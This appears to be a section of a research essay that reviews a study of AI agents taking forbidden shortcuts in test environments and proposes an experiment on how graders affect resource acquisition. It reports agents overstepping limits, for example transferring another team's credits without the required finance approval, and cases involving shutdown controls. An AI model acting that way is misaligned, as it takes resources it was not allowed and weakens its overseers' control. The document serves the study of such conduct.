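*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested actions directly by giving ten models seven office and computing tasks in closed test environments. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud service will slow down unless the agent deals with a shortage of credits. The agent can reduce the service's use or request an extension, but it also has a tool that moves credits from another team, a transfer that needs the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can submit a GPU job under its assigned account or under someone else's, which has more generous limits.

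The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the environment, so a run counted only if the agent had acted. The shortcut appeared in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The published differences between versions give these counts:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 (1.9%) |
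| The same, with success described as critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

Blocking the official route multiplied the rate by nine, while telling the agents that the task was critical didn't change it. This fits the idea that a binding limit matters more than general pressure to succeed. The agents also rarely used a permitted shortcut that didn't help, so they weren't just trying every tool they found.

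Many of the agents moved along the scale in order. An AI-assisted review confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts towards the assigned task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In one run where the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 reduced the service's use but was still 500 credits short, so it transferred them from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

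Results varied widely around the average. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three tasks accounted for 73 cases: the credit transfer and two that concerned maintenance and shutdown controls. The GPU account was not among them. The total therefore doesn't measure how often models acquired resources, and it can't predict how often newer models would do so in real work.

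In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when reporting the obstacle counted as completing the task. Reminding the models of the rules or stating them explicitly had the same effect. For the market report, the equivalent would be to accept a report that says which estimates the agent couldn't support within its budget.

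Unsolvable tasks also contributed to OpenAI's July incident. 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI now plans more graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

*Instrumental Choices* tested finished models without training them further, and none of its versions changed how a grader would score the result. It can show that a blocked route leads some agents to take resources, but not whether training on an open-ended grader would make them do so more often.

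### The missing experiment

To isolate the grader's effect, a developer would train copies of one model on the same tasks, varying the grader, the tools and the budget size independently. The developer would then give the agents the same opportunities to acquire resources and use software to count how often they reached each of the five steps.

All three graders could use the same judge and the same rubric. The first would use the rubric score as the reward, capped at a pass mark of 0.8, and the second would use the full score. The third would have the judge compare reports and reward each one according to the share of comparisons it wins. Any difference in behaviour would then come from the form of the reward rather than the judge's standard for a good report.

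The table uses the invented search curve to predict how much ten extra searches would add to the reward for each combination at three budgets. For comparisons, the opponent is a report written within the original budget, and the judge's estimate of each report's quality has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Grader | 10 to 20 searches | 20 to 30 searches | 50 to 60 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
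| Pass mark of 0.8, with partial credit | 0.149 | 0 | 0 |
| Full rubric score | 0.227 | 0.079 | 0.003 |
| Comparisons | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The budget of 20 searches, in the middle column, offers the best test. It is enough to reach the pass mark, so an agent trained with the pass mark gains nothing from a larger budget, while agents trained with the other two graders still benefit from one. With 10 searches, agents have a reason to seek more under every grader. With 50, the gains are so small that even a real effect would be hard to detect. If, at a budget of 20, agents trained on comparisons acquired more than agents trained with the pass mark, the open-ended reward would be the likely cause.

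Three groups of agents should have progressively more tools. The first would have only search and a way to ask for more, the second would also have a quota tool that the rules let it use, and the third would also find a colleague's login. The databases, accounts and money would all be simulated in a closed environment, so an agent could take them without harming anyone.

Some of the available resources should be useless, such as a login to a database about an unrelated industry. If agents took the useless login as often as the useful one, they would probably be acting out of habit rather than seeking a higher score. ROME's mining would fit this pattern, since the coins didn't help with its tasks.

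Before training, the developer would also need to measure how often the model acquires resources. If it never does, a rate of zero after training would be little evidence about the grader. One solution is to start some runs from a copy fine-tuned on a few examples of acquisition, and check whether training then makes the behaviour more or less common.

Three graders, three sets of tools and three budgets make 27 combinations. With three training runs for each, the full experiment would need 81 runs. A smaller version could keep only the pass-mark and comparison graders, give every agent all the tools, and use budgets of 10 and 20, which would take 12 runs.

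Comparing rates of rare behaviour also requires many tests. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 590 independent tests in each condition. A chance event in a model's training can affect every test of that model, so repeated tests of it are not fully independent. The experiment therefore needs several training runs per condition, not just more tests of the same model.

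Researchers have completed parts of this experiment, but apparently nobody has varied the grader during training and then counted acquisitions.

| Study | What it varied | What it counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Whether the official route worked, and whether the shortcut was permitted and useful | Actions in the test environment | Training and different graders |
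| Alparslan and colleagues | The stage of training | Plans written in text | Tools, budgets and a separate test of the grader |
| Tang and colleagues | The penalty for searching during training | Searches | Anything the agent could acquire |

Alparslan and colleagues recommend comparing different ways of checking answers. The tasks from *Instrumental Choices* would be a practical place to start, since their code is public and repeating all 1,680 runs costs about $300. A developer could train two copies of an open model, one graded against a pass mark and one graded by comparing answers, and test both on the credit and GPU tasks, though training the copies would probably cost far more than testing them.
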